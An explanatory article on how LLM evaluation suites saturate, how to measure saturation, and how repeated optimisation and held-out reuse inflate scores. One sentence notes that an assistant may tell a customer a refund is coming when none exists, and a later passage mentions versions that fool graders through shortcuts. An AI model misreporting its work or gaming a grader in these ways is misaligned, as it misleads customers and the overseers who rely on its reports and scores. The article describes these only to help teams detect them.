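# Benchmark saturation and the replacement of evaluation suites for language model products

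## What is an evaluation suite, and what does it mean for one to be saturated?

An evaluation suite is a collection of test tasks and grading rules that people use to score a language model or a product built from one. Teams that build with language models use the scores to compare versions, find faults, and decide whether a change is ready for users. A suite is saturated when the best systems' scores are crowded together near the top of the scale and a higher score no longer indicates a better system. Suites become saturated as models improve and teams work to raise their scores.

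### The parts of a suite

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to handle customers' messages about refunds and cancellations. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools, in this case to look up orders, cancel them, or refund money. Before launch, the team writes fifty test cases. This is roughly in line with Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures.

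In one of the fifty tests, a frustrated customer wants a refund for a broken kettle worth $40. Each such test, with fixed inputs and a stated criterion of success, is called a task, and each attempt at it is a trial. The team runs several trials of each task because a language model's output varies from run to run, which makes a single trial weak evidence.

A grader decides whether the assistant passed. It can be code, another language model or a person, and one task often needs more than one grader. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, code checks that the refund went through, that the assistant verified the customer's identity, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the assistant showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The code has to check the shop's database as well as the conversation, because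 an assistant can tell a customer that a refund is on its way when none exists.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies the instructions and tools, runs the tasks, and records each step and grade. For a support assistant, it usually also includes a second language model that plays the customer. Changing either the harness or the model being tested can change the score.

The score is usually the share of tasks passed, but it depends on what counts as a pass. If the assistant handles the kettle correctly in 75% of trials, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials and a 42% chance of succeeding every time. If every task in the suite were like this one, the product would look nearly perfect when one success in three counts as a pass, but would fail more often than not when all three trials must succeed. Anthropic considers the strict count especially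 important for customer-facing agents, because customers expect them to work every time.

### Benchmarks and product suites

The shop's fifty tasks make up a product suite, which one team built to test its own product's model, prompts, tools and code together. A benchmark is a suite that organisations share to compare different models. MMLU, for instance, is an exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, designed so that a web search would not be enough to answer them.

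Benchmark scores can help the shop choose a model to start from, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether to ship a new version of the assistant. *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, gives a similar example of an agent that cancels orders. The agent must select the right order and wait for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer that the order is cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond gives little information about whether the agent will do either, since the benchmark has no connection to the company's systems. A product suite tests both, and it also catches faults outside the model, such as a refund tool that returns the wrong order number.

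Anthropic reports that when a stronger model comes out, teams with an evaluation suite for their product can work out the model's strengths, adjust their prompts and upgrade within days, while teams without one face weeks of testing.

The shop's evaluation suite and a research benchmark need not saturate at the same time. The shop's assistant might pass all fifty tasks in the suite while the best models still fail half of some research benchmark. A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond might still be very bad at applying the shop's rules on gift cards.

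### Why 98% can be a good score or a useless one

In a product suite, how useful a score is depends on the purpose of the tasks. Teams measure improvement with a capability suite, which contains tasks the product often fails. A regression suite contains tasks the product already passes, so that the team can catch anything a change breaks. For example, an engineer might rewrite the prompt to make refunds smoother and accidentally break cancellations.

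A score of 98% on a suite of fifty tasks means that one task fails. In a regression suite, that task used to work, so the team should investigate it right away. Regression suites are meant to score close to 100% so that any drop stands out. In a capability suite, the same score leaves the team only one task to fix and at most two points to gain. A new version that is far better at difficult refunds may then get the same score as the old one.

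*AI Evals* warns that a team passing 100% of its tests is probably not challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate might be more meaningful. This is sound advice only for capability suites, because a 70% pass rate on a regression suite would be an emergency.

Once an agent has launched and the team has tuned it, Anthropic lets capability tasks with high pass rates "graduate" into the regression suite, where they check that the product can still reliably do what it once could barely do. A saturated capability suite therefore remains useful, but the team needs a new one to measure further progress. Anthropic's engineers often build features that work only passably today, betting that models will handle them well in a few months. When a new model arrives, they can run a capability suite that started at a low pass rate to see which of those bets were right. A suite that was already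 saturated would not show this.

### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top-performing models are statistically indistinguishable on it and their scores are approaching its ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but their scores are not yet near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

GPQA Diamond clearly meets both conditions. On 1 September 2026, the top model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard had a score of 95.45% and the third had 94.70%, a gap of about one and a half questions out of 198. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash tied at 93.43%, although Fable's list price was about thirteen times as high. The two may be equally good at graduate science, but the benchmark can no longer show whether they are. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

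A suite has stagnated, rather than saturated, when models' scores cluster together but the task is still unsolved. Suppose the shop tests assistants from five vendors on tasks with long, tangled return policies, and all five score between 38% and 41%. The models may share a weakness, the graders may be rejecting good answers, or the suite may have too few tasks to show real differences. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a stagnated benchmark can become informative again when a new kind of model appears, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools. This is less likely with a saturated benchmark because scores have little room left to rise.

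The ceiling is often lower than 100%. If two of the shop's fifty tasks contain mistakes that make them impossible to pass fairly, a perfect assistant gets 96%, and this highest fair score is the suite's noise ceiling. Anthropic's definition of saturation allows for this, since an agent only has to pass all of the *solvable* tasks. The definition also doesn't involve comparing rival models, which suits a product team that may only be comparing this week's version with last week's. Few teams know their noise ceiling precisely, so it is hard for them to tell saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, computed from leaderboard scores, uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling.

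Human performance is a poor threshold for saturation. PhD experts score about 65% on GPQA, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. The results table in OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public library for running benchmarks, lists 75.7% for the model o1 and 83.4% for the later o3. Scores in 2026 are above 95%. Retiring GPQA when models matched the experts would have meant losing a benchmark that could still measure about thirty points of improvement.

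### When saturation is good news

A saturated suite can mean the work is done. If the shop's fifty tasks fairly represent what its customers ask for, and the assistant passes all of them every time, then refunds and cancellations are solved for practical purposes. The team can move the tasks into its regression suite and spend its time elsewhere. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself and can reflect real mastery when a valid benchmark measures a clearly defined capability.

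Saturation can also mean that the test can no longer distinguish better versions of the assistant from worse ones. Suppose all fifty tasks involve one item, one payment and a clear policy, and two versions pass them all. Given a half-returned order that the customer paid for partly by gift card, one version handles it correctly and the other refunds the wrong amount. The team can't tell from the scores alone which situation it is in, so it has to get evidence elsewhere, by writing harder tasks or by reading what the assistant did in real conversations.

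MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has lost some of its ability to distinguish between models, as results on a harder version show. MMLU-Pro, a successor released in 2024, has over 12,000 questions with ten answer options each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, gives the gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, as 1% on MMLU and 9% on MMLU-Pro. A buyer who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that the two models were almost equally good.

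The same thing happens to product teams. Anthropic recounts that Qodo, a code review startup, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem and did not capture its gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new suite around agents, which gave it a much clearer picture. This is one company's experience, reported by the firm that sells the model, but the mechanism is plausible. When a model already passes most of a suite, only the hardest tasks are left to solve, so even a large improvement in capability raises the score very little. A team that mistakes the small increase in score for a small improvement in capability may reject a model it should adopt.

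### The cycle

Much of the history of language-model testing repeats one cycle. Someone builds a suite that current systems mostly fail. Developers raise their scores on it, partly by making better models and partly by tuning their systems to the suite. Eventually the leading scores are so close to the maximum, and to each other, that the suite no longer separates good systems from better ones. Then someone builds a harder suite.

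*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU in September 2020 and found that most models scored close to random guessing. The largest version of GPT-3 got 43.9%, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best score to be 57.1% by June 2022, but the model Gopher reached 60% in 2021. OpenAI's o3 reached 93.3% in 2025. More recently, Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.67% on a version of the exam translated into 14 other languages, according to *Section 6*, a summary of test results for that model.

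HumanEval came out in 2021, and by 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 99.3% on it. In OpenAI's table, o3 gets 88.4% on HumanEval, below the 93.8% of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, yet it beats that model by 18 points on GPQA. HumanEval scores this high are therefore a poor guide to which model is more capable. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the table in July 2025.

The GPQA benchmark came out in November 2023. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 scored 41.4%, and GPT-6 Astra now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 96.3%. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), the research group Epoch AI credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but said it was clearly saturated.

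Replacement benchmarks also become saturated. According to Stanford HAI, by early 2026 the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored above 87%, within a little over four points of one another. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, has since replaced MMLU-Pro and two other saturated benchmarks with harder tests of business tasks, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in August 2024 and recommended a different one in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar games.

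## How can saturation be measured, and how common is it?

If two models score 81% and 77% on the same benchmark, the higher-scoring one may be better, or it may have been lucky in which tasks were on the test. Deciding whether the top models are tied requires knowing how large a gap luck alone could produce. In the most systematic count so far, 29 of 60 well-known text benchmarks no longer separate the leading models well. That count depends heavily on how large a gap its formula attributes to luck.

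### The standard error of a score

The shop's fifty tasks are a sample. Customers will send thousands of requests that nobody wrote a test for, and the team wants to know how the assistant would do on those too. A different set of fifty tasks would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to evaluation statistics from Anthropic, gives the formula for pass-or-fail tasks:

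SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

Here, s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. If the assistant passes 40 of its 50 tasks, the standard error is 5.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 69% to 91%. With 500 tasks and the same score, the standard error is 1.8 points. The team needs four times as many tasks to halve the standard error.

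This formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. The team learns much less from ten wordings of the kettle complaint than from ten different complaints. Miller checked two benchmarks with related questions, using Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in many languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the simple one. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, it was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

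Running each task several times reduces the standard error. In an example of Miller's where the tasks range evenly from very easy to very hard, four runs per task halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of the single-run variance, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

The simplest way to calculate the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is to take the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Suppose model A passes 405 of 500 tasks (81%) and model B passes 385 (77%). The standard error of the gap is 2.6 points, so the 4-point gap is only 1.55 standard errors. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so a buyer could not rule out that the models are equally good.

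The buyer can measure the gap more precisely by comparing the models task by task. Suppose both models pass 353 of the tasks, A alone passes 52, and B alone passes 32. The tasks on which they agree don't show which model is better, and accounting for this lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. The 4-point gap is then 2.2 standard errors, which is enough to favour A. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in noise, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general rule. The method requires each model's result on every task, which leaderboards often leave out.

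### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use the standard error to build a saturation index between 0 and 1, which anyone can compute from leaderboard scores and the number of tasks. For example, a benchmark might have 500 tasks, with the best model scoring 81% and the fifth best scoring 77%.

1. Subtract the fifth-best score from the best. The gap is 4 points.
2. Replace the number of tasks, n, with an "effective" number, n to the power 0.5. For 500 tasks this is 22.4.
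3. Work out the standard error of the gap as if the test had only that many tasks: √((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 22.4) = 0.122, or 12.2 points.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error to get the normalised range, R. Here R = 4 / 12.2 = 0.33.
5. The index is exp(−R²), which here is 0.90.

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie exactly, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or more. The example's index is 0.898 before rounding, so its saturation counts as high.

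Step 2 has an enormous effect, because it treats a test of 500 tasks as if it had 22. The reason Akhtar and colleagues give is practical: they did not want the result to depend too strongly on test size. Their formula allows any exponent from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is the default. An exponent of 1 would use the real number of tasks. The scores in this table are the same in every row:

| Exponent | Effective tasks | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
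|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 12.2 points | 0.33 | 0.90 | High |
| 0.75 | 106 | 5.6 points | 0.71 | 0.60 | Moderate |
| 1 | 500 | 2.6 points | 1.55 | 0.09 | Low |

Real benchmarks move just as much. Akhtar and colleagues publish worked figures for five of them, and it is easy to redo the sums with an exponent of 1:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth | Index, exponent 0.5 | Index, exponent 1 |
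|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

Three of the five benchmarks are at high or very high saturation with the default exponent, but with an exponent of 1, only LiveBench barely reaches the high level.

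### Which exponent is right?

Neither 0.5 nor 1 is clearly right. An exponent of 1 leaves the simple standard error unadjusted, and there is good evidence that this error is too small. If Messing's finding applies, the true standard error is between 1.7 and 2.5 times the usual figure, and the 81% and 77% example would have a moderate index of 0.42 to 0.68. The default exponent of 0.5 makes the standard error 4.7 times as large for a 500-task benchmark and 7.1 times as large for one with 2,500 tasks, and it is unclear why a longer test should need a larger correction.

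An exponent of 1 also fits badly with the labels. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, chance alone would typically put the best about 1.6 standard errors above the worst. With that exponent, the index would be about 0.07, or "low saturation", for a perfect tie. The gap in the example, 1.55 standard errors, is about what such a tie would produce. So "high" may well be a fair description of that benchmark, even though the discount that produces it is arbitrary.

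The labels also overstate how well some benchmarks separate the top models. Akhtar and colleagues give a yes-or-no test as well, which counts the top models as statistically similar if the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors. This is equivalent to an index above about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam has an index of 0.22, so it fails to separate its first and fifth models by this test, although Akhtar and colleagues describe it as retaining "strong discriminative power". Most benchmarks in the "low saturation" band also fail the test.

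The index works best for flagging benchmarks that need a closer look. Anyone deciding whether to retire one should also check the raw gap, the number of tasks and, if possible, the results for each task.

### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept only those that appeared in at least five of the documents. They then searched for more benchmarks to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones. Every benchmark, including these additions, needed public documentation, a clear scoring method and a usable leaderboard. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, languages, answer format and who wrote the questions, and a second person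 reviewed each entry.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. This finding applies to well-known benchmarks, as the sample left out most of the benchmarks that developers mentioned. Developers have also had strong reason to do well on the benchmarks they keep reporting.

The team also tested several common beliefs about which benchmarks last:

- **Age.** Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant.
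- **Private test sets.** Benchmarks that keep their test data hidden were about as saturated as public ones.
- **Answer format.** There was no meaningful difference between the 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with open-ended ones.
- **Language.** The 44 English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than the 16 multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.
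- **Authorship.** Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.
- **Templates.** Benchmarks that generate questions from a fixed pattern did not differ significantly from the rest.
- **Popularity.** Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the link was not significant once the team controlled for age.
- **Known faults.** The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the 20 without. They were also about 20 months older.

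When the team put these properties into one regression, age and test size had the most consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that top scores gradually move closer together as developers repeatedly optimise against a fixed test, but say their data can't establish the cause.

### How firm are the findings?

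The result on private test sets is the most surprising and the weakest. Akhtar and colleagues' slides on the study list private test sets under "Myth Busting" and state flatly that they have no protective effect. But the comparison rests on four private benchmarks and 56 public ones. (Another version of the paper counts eight private ones.) Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance would produce a split like that about 6% of the time, given that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated overall. A simple count therefore could not have shown a benefit at the usual 5% threshold. The study gives no good reason to think that hiding the test data makes a benchmark last longer, but it doesn't rule that out.

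The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. In the earlier example, with top scores of 81% and 77%, increasing the benchmark from 500 tasks to 5,000 lowers the index from 0.90 to 0.71, even though the scores are unchanged. Some of this drop is legitimate, because a larger test can detect smaller differences. But Akhtar and colleagues list test size alongside age as one of the strongest predictors of saturation, and the formula would produce part of that relationship, and part of the regression's very close fit, however the models performed. Adding tasks will help a team measure small gaps more precisely, but it will not stop scores from climbing.

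The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It measures only the gap between the top models, and because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling, the leader is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five worked examples, but its best score is only 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks may therefore include some that no model has come close to solving.

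GPQA Diamond shows that a high saturation index can be misleading. In the study's data, the best model scored 87.7% and the fifth best scored 82.9%. These scores give an index of 0.88 when calculated with the benchmark's 198 questions, or 0.80 with the 564 that the study lists, and both count as high saturation. The top five models were too close to separate with 198 questions, but the best score has since risen by almost nine points, so the benchmark could still measure progress.

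It is hard to tell whether expert-made benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, because the crowdsourced ones are significantly older as a group. The advantage of expert-made benchmarks depends on comparing a fairly small number of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years, but even the third benchmark in that series, ARC-AGI-3, is now nearly solved.

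Leaderboards are also an imperfect source, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. Many are out of date, and different leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different settings. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models. Developers may drop a benchmark because it is saturated, to save money, or to avoid an unflattering comparison. Whatever the reason, the top five models on the leaderboard are then no longer the five best models. If the scores of the older models left there differ widely, the benchmark will look less saturated than it is.

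The most reliable of these results is that top scores are tightly bunched on nearly half of the benchmarks, though that share could be a good deal higher or lower under another reasonable exponent. The findings on what makes a benchmark last are more tentative and need further study.

### Other definitions give other answers

Saturation has no agreed measure. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models tested score above 80%. The study covers tests of whether a model can tell what a user wants, a skill the shop's assistant needs. On one of these tests, SNIPS, 32 of 41 models scored above 80%. They included BLOOM-7B, which scored 91.4% despite doing very badly on the other tests.

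This rule is easy to apply, and it suits a team choosing among many models of mixed quality. But the result depends on which models are included. Adding twenty weak models could make a saturated benchmark look unsaturated, even if the best models' scores stayed the same. The 80% line also works poorly on hard tests where scores above it still distinguish the best models, as they did on GPQA.

The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) scores how much room for improvement a benchmark has left and projects how that room will shrink, which Akhtar and colleagues' index does not do. LiveBench, for example, has up to 21 points of headroom, depending on its noise ceiling, but it looks saturated if one considers only the gap between the top models, because its leaders are tied at 79%.

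*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the saturation index and the top score together. It covers coding, maths and question-answering benchmarks from the 60-benchmark dataset and adds seven writing benchmarks. Six of the seven writing benchmarks were highly saturated, but most had top scores well below the maximum. The highly saturated maths benchmarks, by contrast, all had nearly perfect top scores.

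Majumdar takes the writing results as a sign that good writing depends partly on readers' tastes, which no model can work out from the prompt. That may be true, but the index is weak evidence for it. Akhtar and colleagues designed their error estimates for accuracy scores on a fixed test and warn that scores from judges, which writing benchmarks usually use, need a different calculation. Short tests also tend to have a high index simply because they are short. The contrast with maths is still useful because it shows how different two benchmarks with the same index can be.

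### An earlier map of 3,765 benchmarks

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied saturation on a much larger scale before any of these measures existed, in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They collected results from 2008 to mid-2021 for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, using the public repository Papers With Code. They traced how the record score on each benchmark changed over time, rather than comparing the top models at one moment.

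An algorithm sorted 1,079 of these curves, from 654 benchmarks, into three groups by shape. In 460 the record rose fairly steadily. In 378, or 35%, it rose early and then levelled off, a pattern that Ott and colleagues labelled "saturation/stagnation". In the remaining 241 it stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

The difference between the 35% and the later 48% doesn't show that saturation has become more common, because the two studies used different benchmarks, and a curve can still be rising while the top five models are almost tied. Ott and colleagues also point out that a curve may be flat because the benchmark has reached its ceiling, the technology has stalled, or researchers have lost interest. From a sample of papers, they estimated that their repository held only about a third of all record-setting results. Missing results can make steady progress look like a plateau followed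 by a leap.

Even so, the map includes little-used benchmarks, which a study of famous ones leaves out. Only 1,935 of the 3,765 benchmarks, about half, had results from three or more points in time. Many of the others probably never became saturated because hardly anyone used them. The map also has 241 curves that were flat before they jumped, and anyone who had retired one of those benchmarks during the plateau would have missed the breakthrough.

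## How does repeated optimisation use up a suite?

Teams can raise a suite's score by improving the product's skill, by training the model on similar tasks, by tuning prompts and settings to the suite, or by trying many versions and keeping the highest scorer. All four leave less room for the score to rise, but only the first is sure to help users. Repeated optimisation makes scores much more misleading when the suite is small. Years of reuse left the ranking of models almost unchanged on image-recognition tests with thousands of examples, but luck alone can add ten points to a score on a suite of fifty tasks.

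### Four routes to a higher score

Suppose the shop's suite has grown to 200 tasks and the assistant passes 80% of them. The team starts hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing the assistant and keeping the changes that raise its score. A month later the assistant passes 90%.

Some of that gain may be real improvement. Perhaps the team switched to a model that reasons better about split payments, so customers who pay partly by gift card now get the right refund. The score would then rise about as much on 200 new tasks.

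The team may also have trained the model on tasks that resemble the test, such as 5,000 practice conversations written in the style of the suite. The model gets better at conversations in that style, which helps customers only to the extent that they write like the test cases. The extreme case is contamination, where the test tasks themselves end up in the training data.

Tuning the prompt, the harness or the effort setting (how long the model may reason before it answers) is harder to judge. The prompt is part of the product, so improving it improves the product, but a line about broken kettles might fix one test and help almost no customers. Letting the assistant make forty tool calls per message might raise the pass rate but make customers wait five minutes for a reply.

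Finally, the team may have tried twenty wordings of the prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Even if all twenty are equally good, one of them will score highest by chance.

A month's work usually mixes all of these, and the score doesn't show the proportions. New tasks can help separate them. A gain from luck disappears on any new tasks, even ones of the same kind. A gain from practising the suite's style remains on new tasks in that style but shrinks on real customers' messages.

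### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant split this into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise.

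In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some error, so choosing the option with the highest measure also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. When twenty prompts are equally good, keeping the one that scores highest selects only for error.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal normally rise together, but pushing up the measure directly doesn't improve the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words, but a model trained to give longer answers produces ones that are no more informative. Similarly, a high score on the refund suite used to go with a broad ability to handle customers, but training on lookalike tasks can raise the score without improving that ability.

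Extremal Goodhart occurs when the link between the score and the quality of the service holds over the usual range but breaks outside it. Some extra reasoning effort probably improves both, but forty tool calls per message may not. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure on purpose, as when a vendor learns what the shop's tests contain and builds a demonstration around them. A score can also rise because the product has improved, which involves none of these mechanisms.

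The kind of error also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

The effect is weak if the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in the goal, the effect can be so strong that, among the top scorers, those with higher measures tend to have lower values of the goal.

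Luck in which tasks a version passes has a roughly normally distributed effect on its score, so a team that picks the top scorer will seldom pick a terrible version because of it. Shortcuts are more dangerous because a version that fools the grader might jump from 80% to 99% with no gain in skill, and a team that always picks the top scorer will keep it.

### Picking the luckiest of twenty versions

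The effect of luck is easiest to calculate when all the prompts are equally good. Suppose the shop tests 20 prompts on its 200 tasks, and each prompt has a true pass rate of 80%, meaning the share it would pass over an endless supply of tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. If the scores behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of the 20 will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, or a little over 5 points. The top-scoring prompt will therefore typically score about 85%, but its expected score on 200 new tasks would still be 80%.

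The table gives the average top score for other numbers of versions and tasks, again with a true pass rate of 80% for every version.

| Versions tried | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| 20 | 90% | 85% | 82% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% | 83% |

These figures assume that the versions' scores are independent, which is unrealistic because every version takes the same tasks. If the suite contains many easy tasks, all the scores rise together and no version gains on the others. When the versions' scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the best shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, and the best of the 20 prompts would score about 82.6%. Twenty wordings of one prompt on one model may well be at least that similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that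 this kind of similarity helps keep heavily reused tests reliable.

Keeping the luckiest prompt does no immediate harm, since it is as good as the other nineteen, but its inflated score distorts the next comparison. Suppose the recorded score is 85% and an engineer then builds a version with a true pass rate of 83%. If the new version's luck is independent of the old one's, it has only about a one-in-five chance of beating the record on the same suite, so the team will probably reject a real improvement of three points.

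In practice, versions do differ in skill, so part of the winner's lead is real. If both skill and luck follow normal distributions, the real share of the winner's lead over the average is the variance in true pass rates divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. If the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the same as the standard error, half of the lead is real. If their standard deviation is only 1 point, the real share is about a ninth. Most of an apparent gain is therefore luck late in a round of hill-climbing, when each change is small. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because one can discount the lead in this way. To do so, the team needs a rough idea of how much its versions' true pass rates differ.

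### What goes wrong when a team reuses a held-out set

The usual protection is a held-out set, made up of tasks that the people building the assistant can't tune to. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard guarantee for such a set. If a team fixes k versions in advance and tests them on n tasks, the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

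With 200 tasks and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the guaranteed margin is 9.6 points for one version, 12.9 for 20 and 16.3 for 1,000. These margins are wide but grow slowly, since going from 20 versions to 1,000 adds only about 3.4 points.

Hill-climbing violates the condition that the team fixes the versions in advance. An engineer writes the eighth version after seeing how the first seven scored, so that version reflects some information about the held-out tasks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that such a model is no longer independent of the test data, which appears to invalidate the guarantee. Statisticians call choices that depend on earlier results adaptive.

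Blum and Hardt show how far this can go by attacking the kind of leaderboard used by Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants predict hidden labels and see their score after each submission. Suppose there are 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each kept set is slightly better than chance on these labels, and the vote combines their advantages. After 400 random submissions, the combined entry would score about 57%. The entrant has learned nothing about the task and would get 50% on new labels.

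Under this attack, the error grows in proportion to √(k/n), far faster than the √(log k / n) growth for versions fixed in advance. A product team wouldn't submit random guesses, but merging the features of its best-scoring versions has some of the same effect.

An honest analyst can also overfit a held-out set by reusing it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each one against the held-out data, and kept those where the two agreed. A classifier built from the 500 strongest remaining features scored over 63% on the held-out set but no better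 than chance on fresh data. The held-out score was inflated because the analyst had already used that set to choose the features.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the team's access to the held-out set. For each version, it compares the scores on the open development data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the development score, so the team learns only that the scores roughly match. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold for "close". Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores.

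Because most answers reveal so little, the holdout set lasts much longer. Thresholdout can safely answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the set, as long as the number of overfitted versions it detects grows no faster than the square of that size. In the random-label experiment, it kept the analyst from overfitting.

This method makes scores less precise and needs a lot of data. The reported accuracy in that experiment could be off by up to 4 points, and even this required a looser setting than the mathematical proof allows. With 200 development tasks and 200 held-out tasks, the two scores of an assistant that passes 80% would differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time by chance, so the shop would use up its budget on false alarms.

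The Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. An entrant can therefore see only a limited number of improvements, and can't use small random fluctuations to decide what to try next. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, at roughly one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the old best. If a new prompt fixes five of the shop's 200 tasks and breaks three, the gain is 1 point and the standard error is 1.4 points, so the team would see the old score again.

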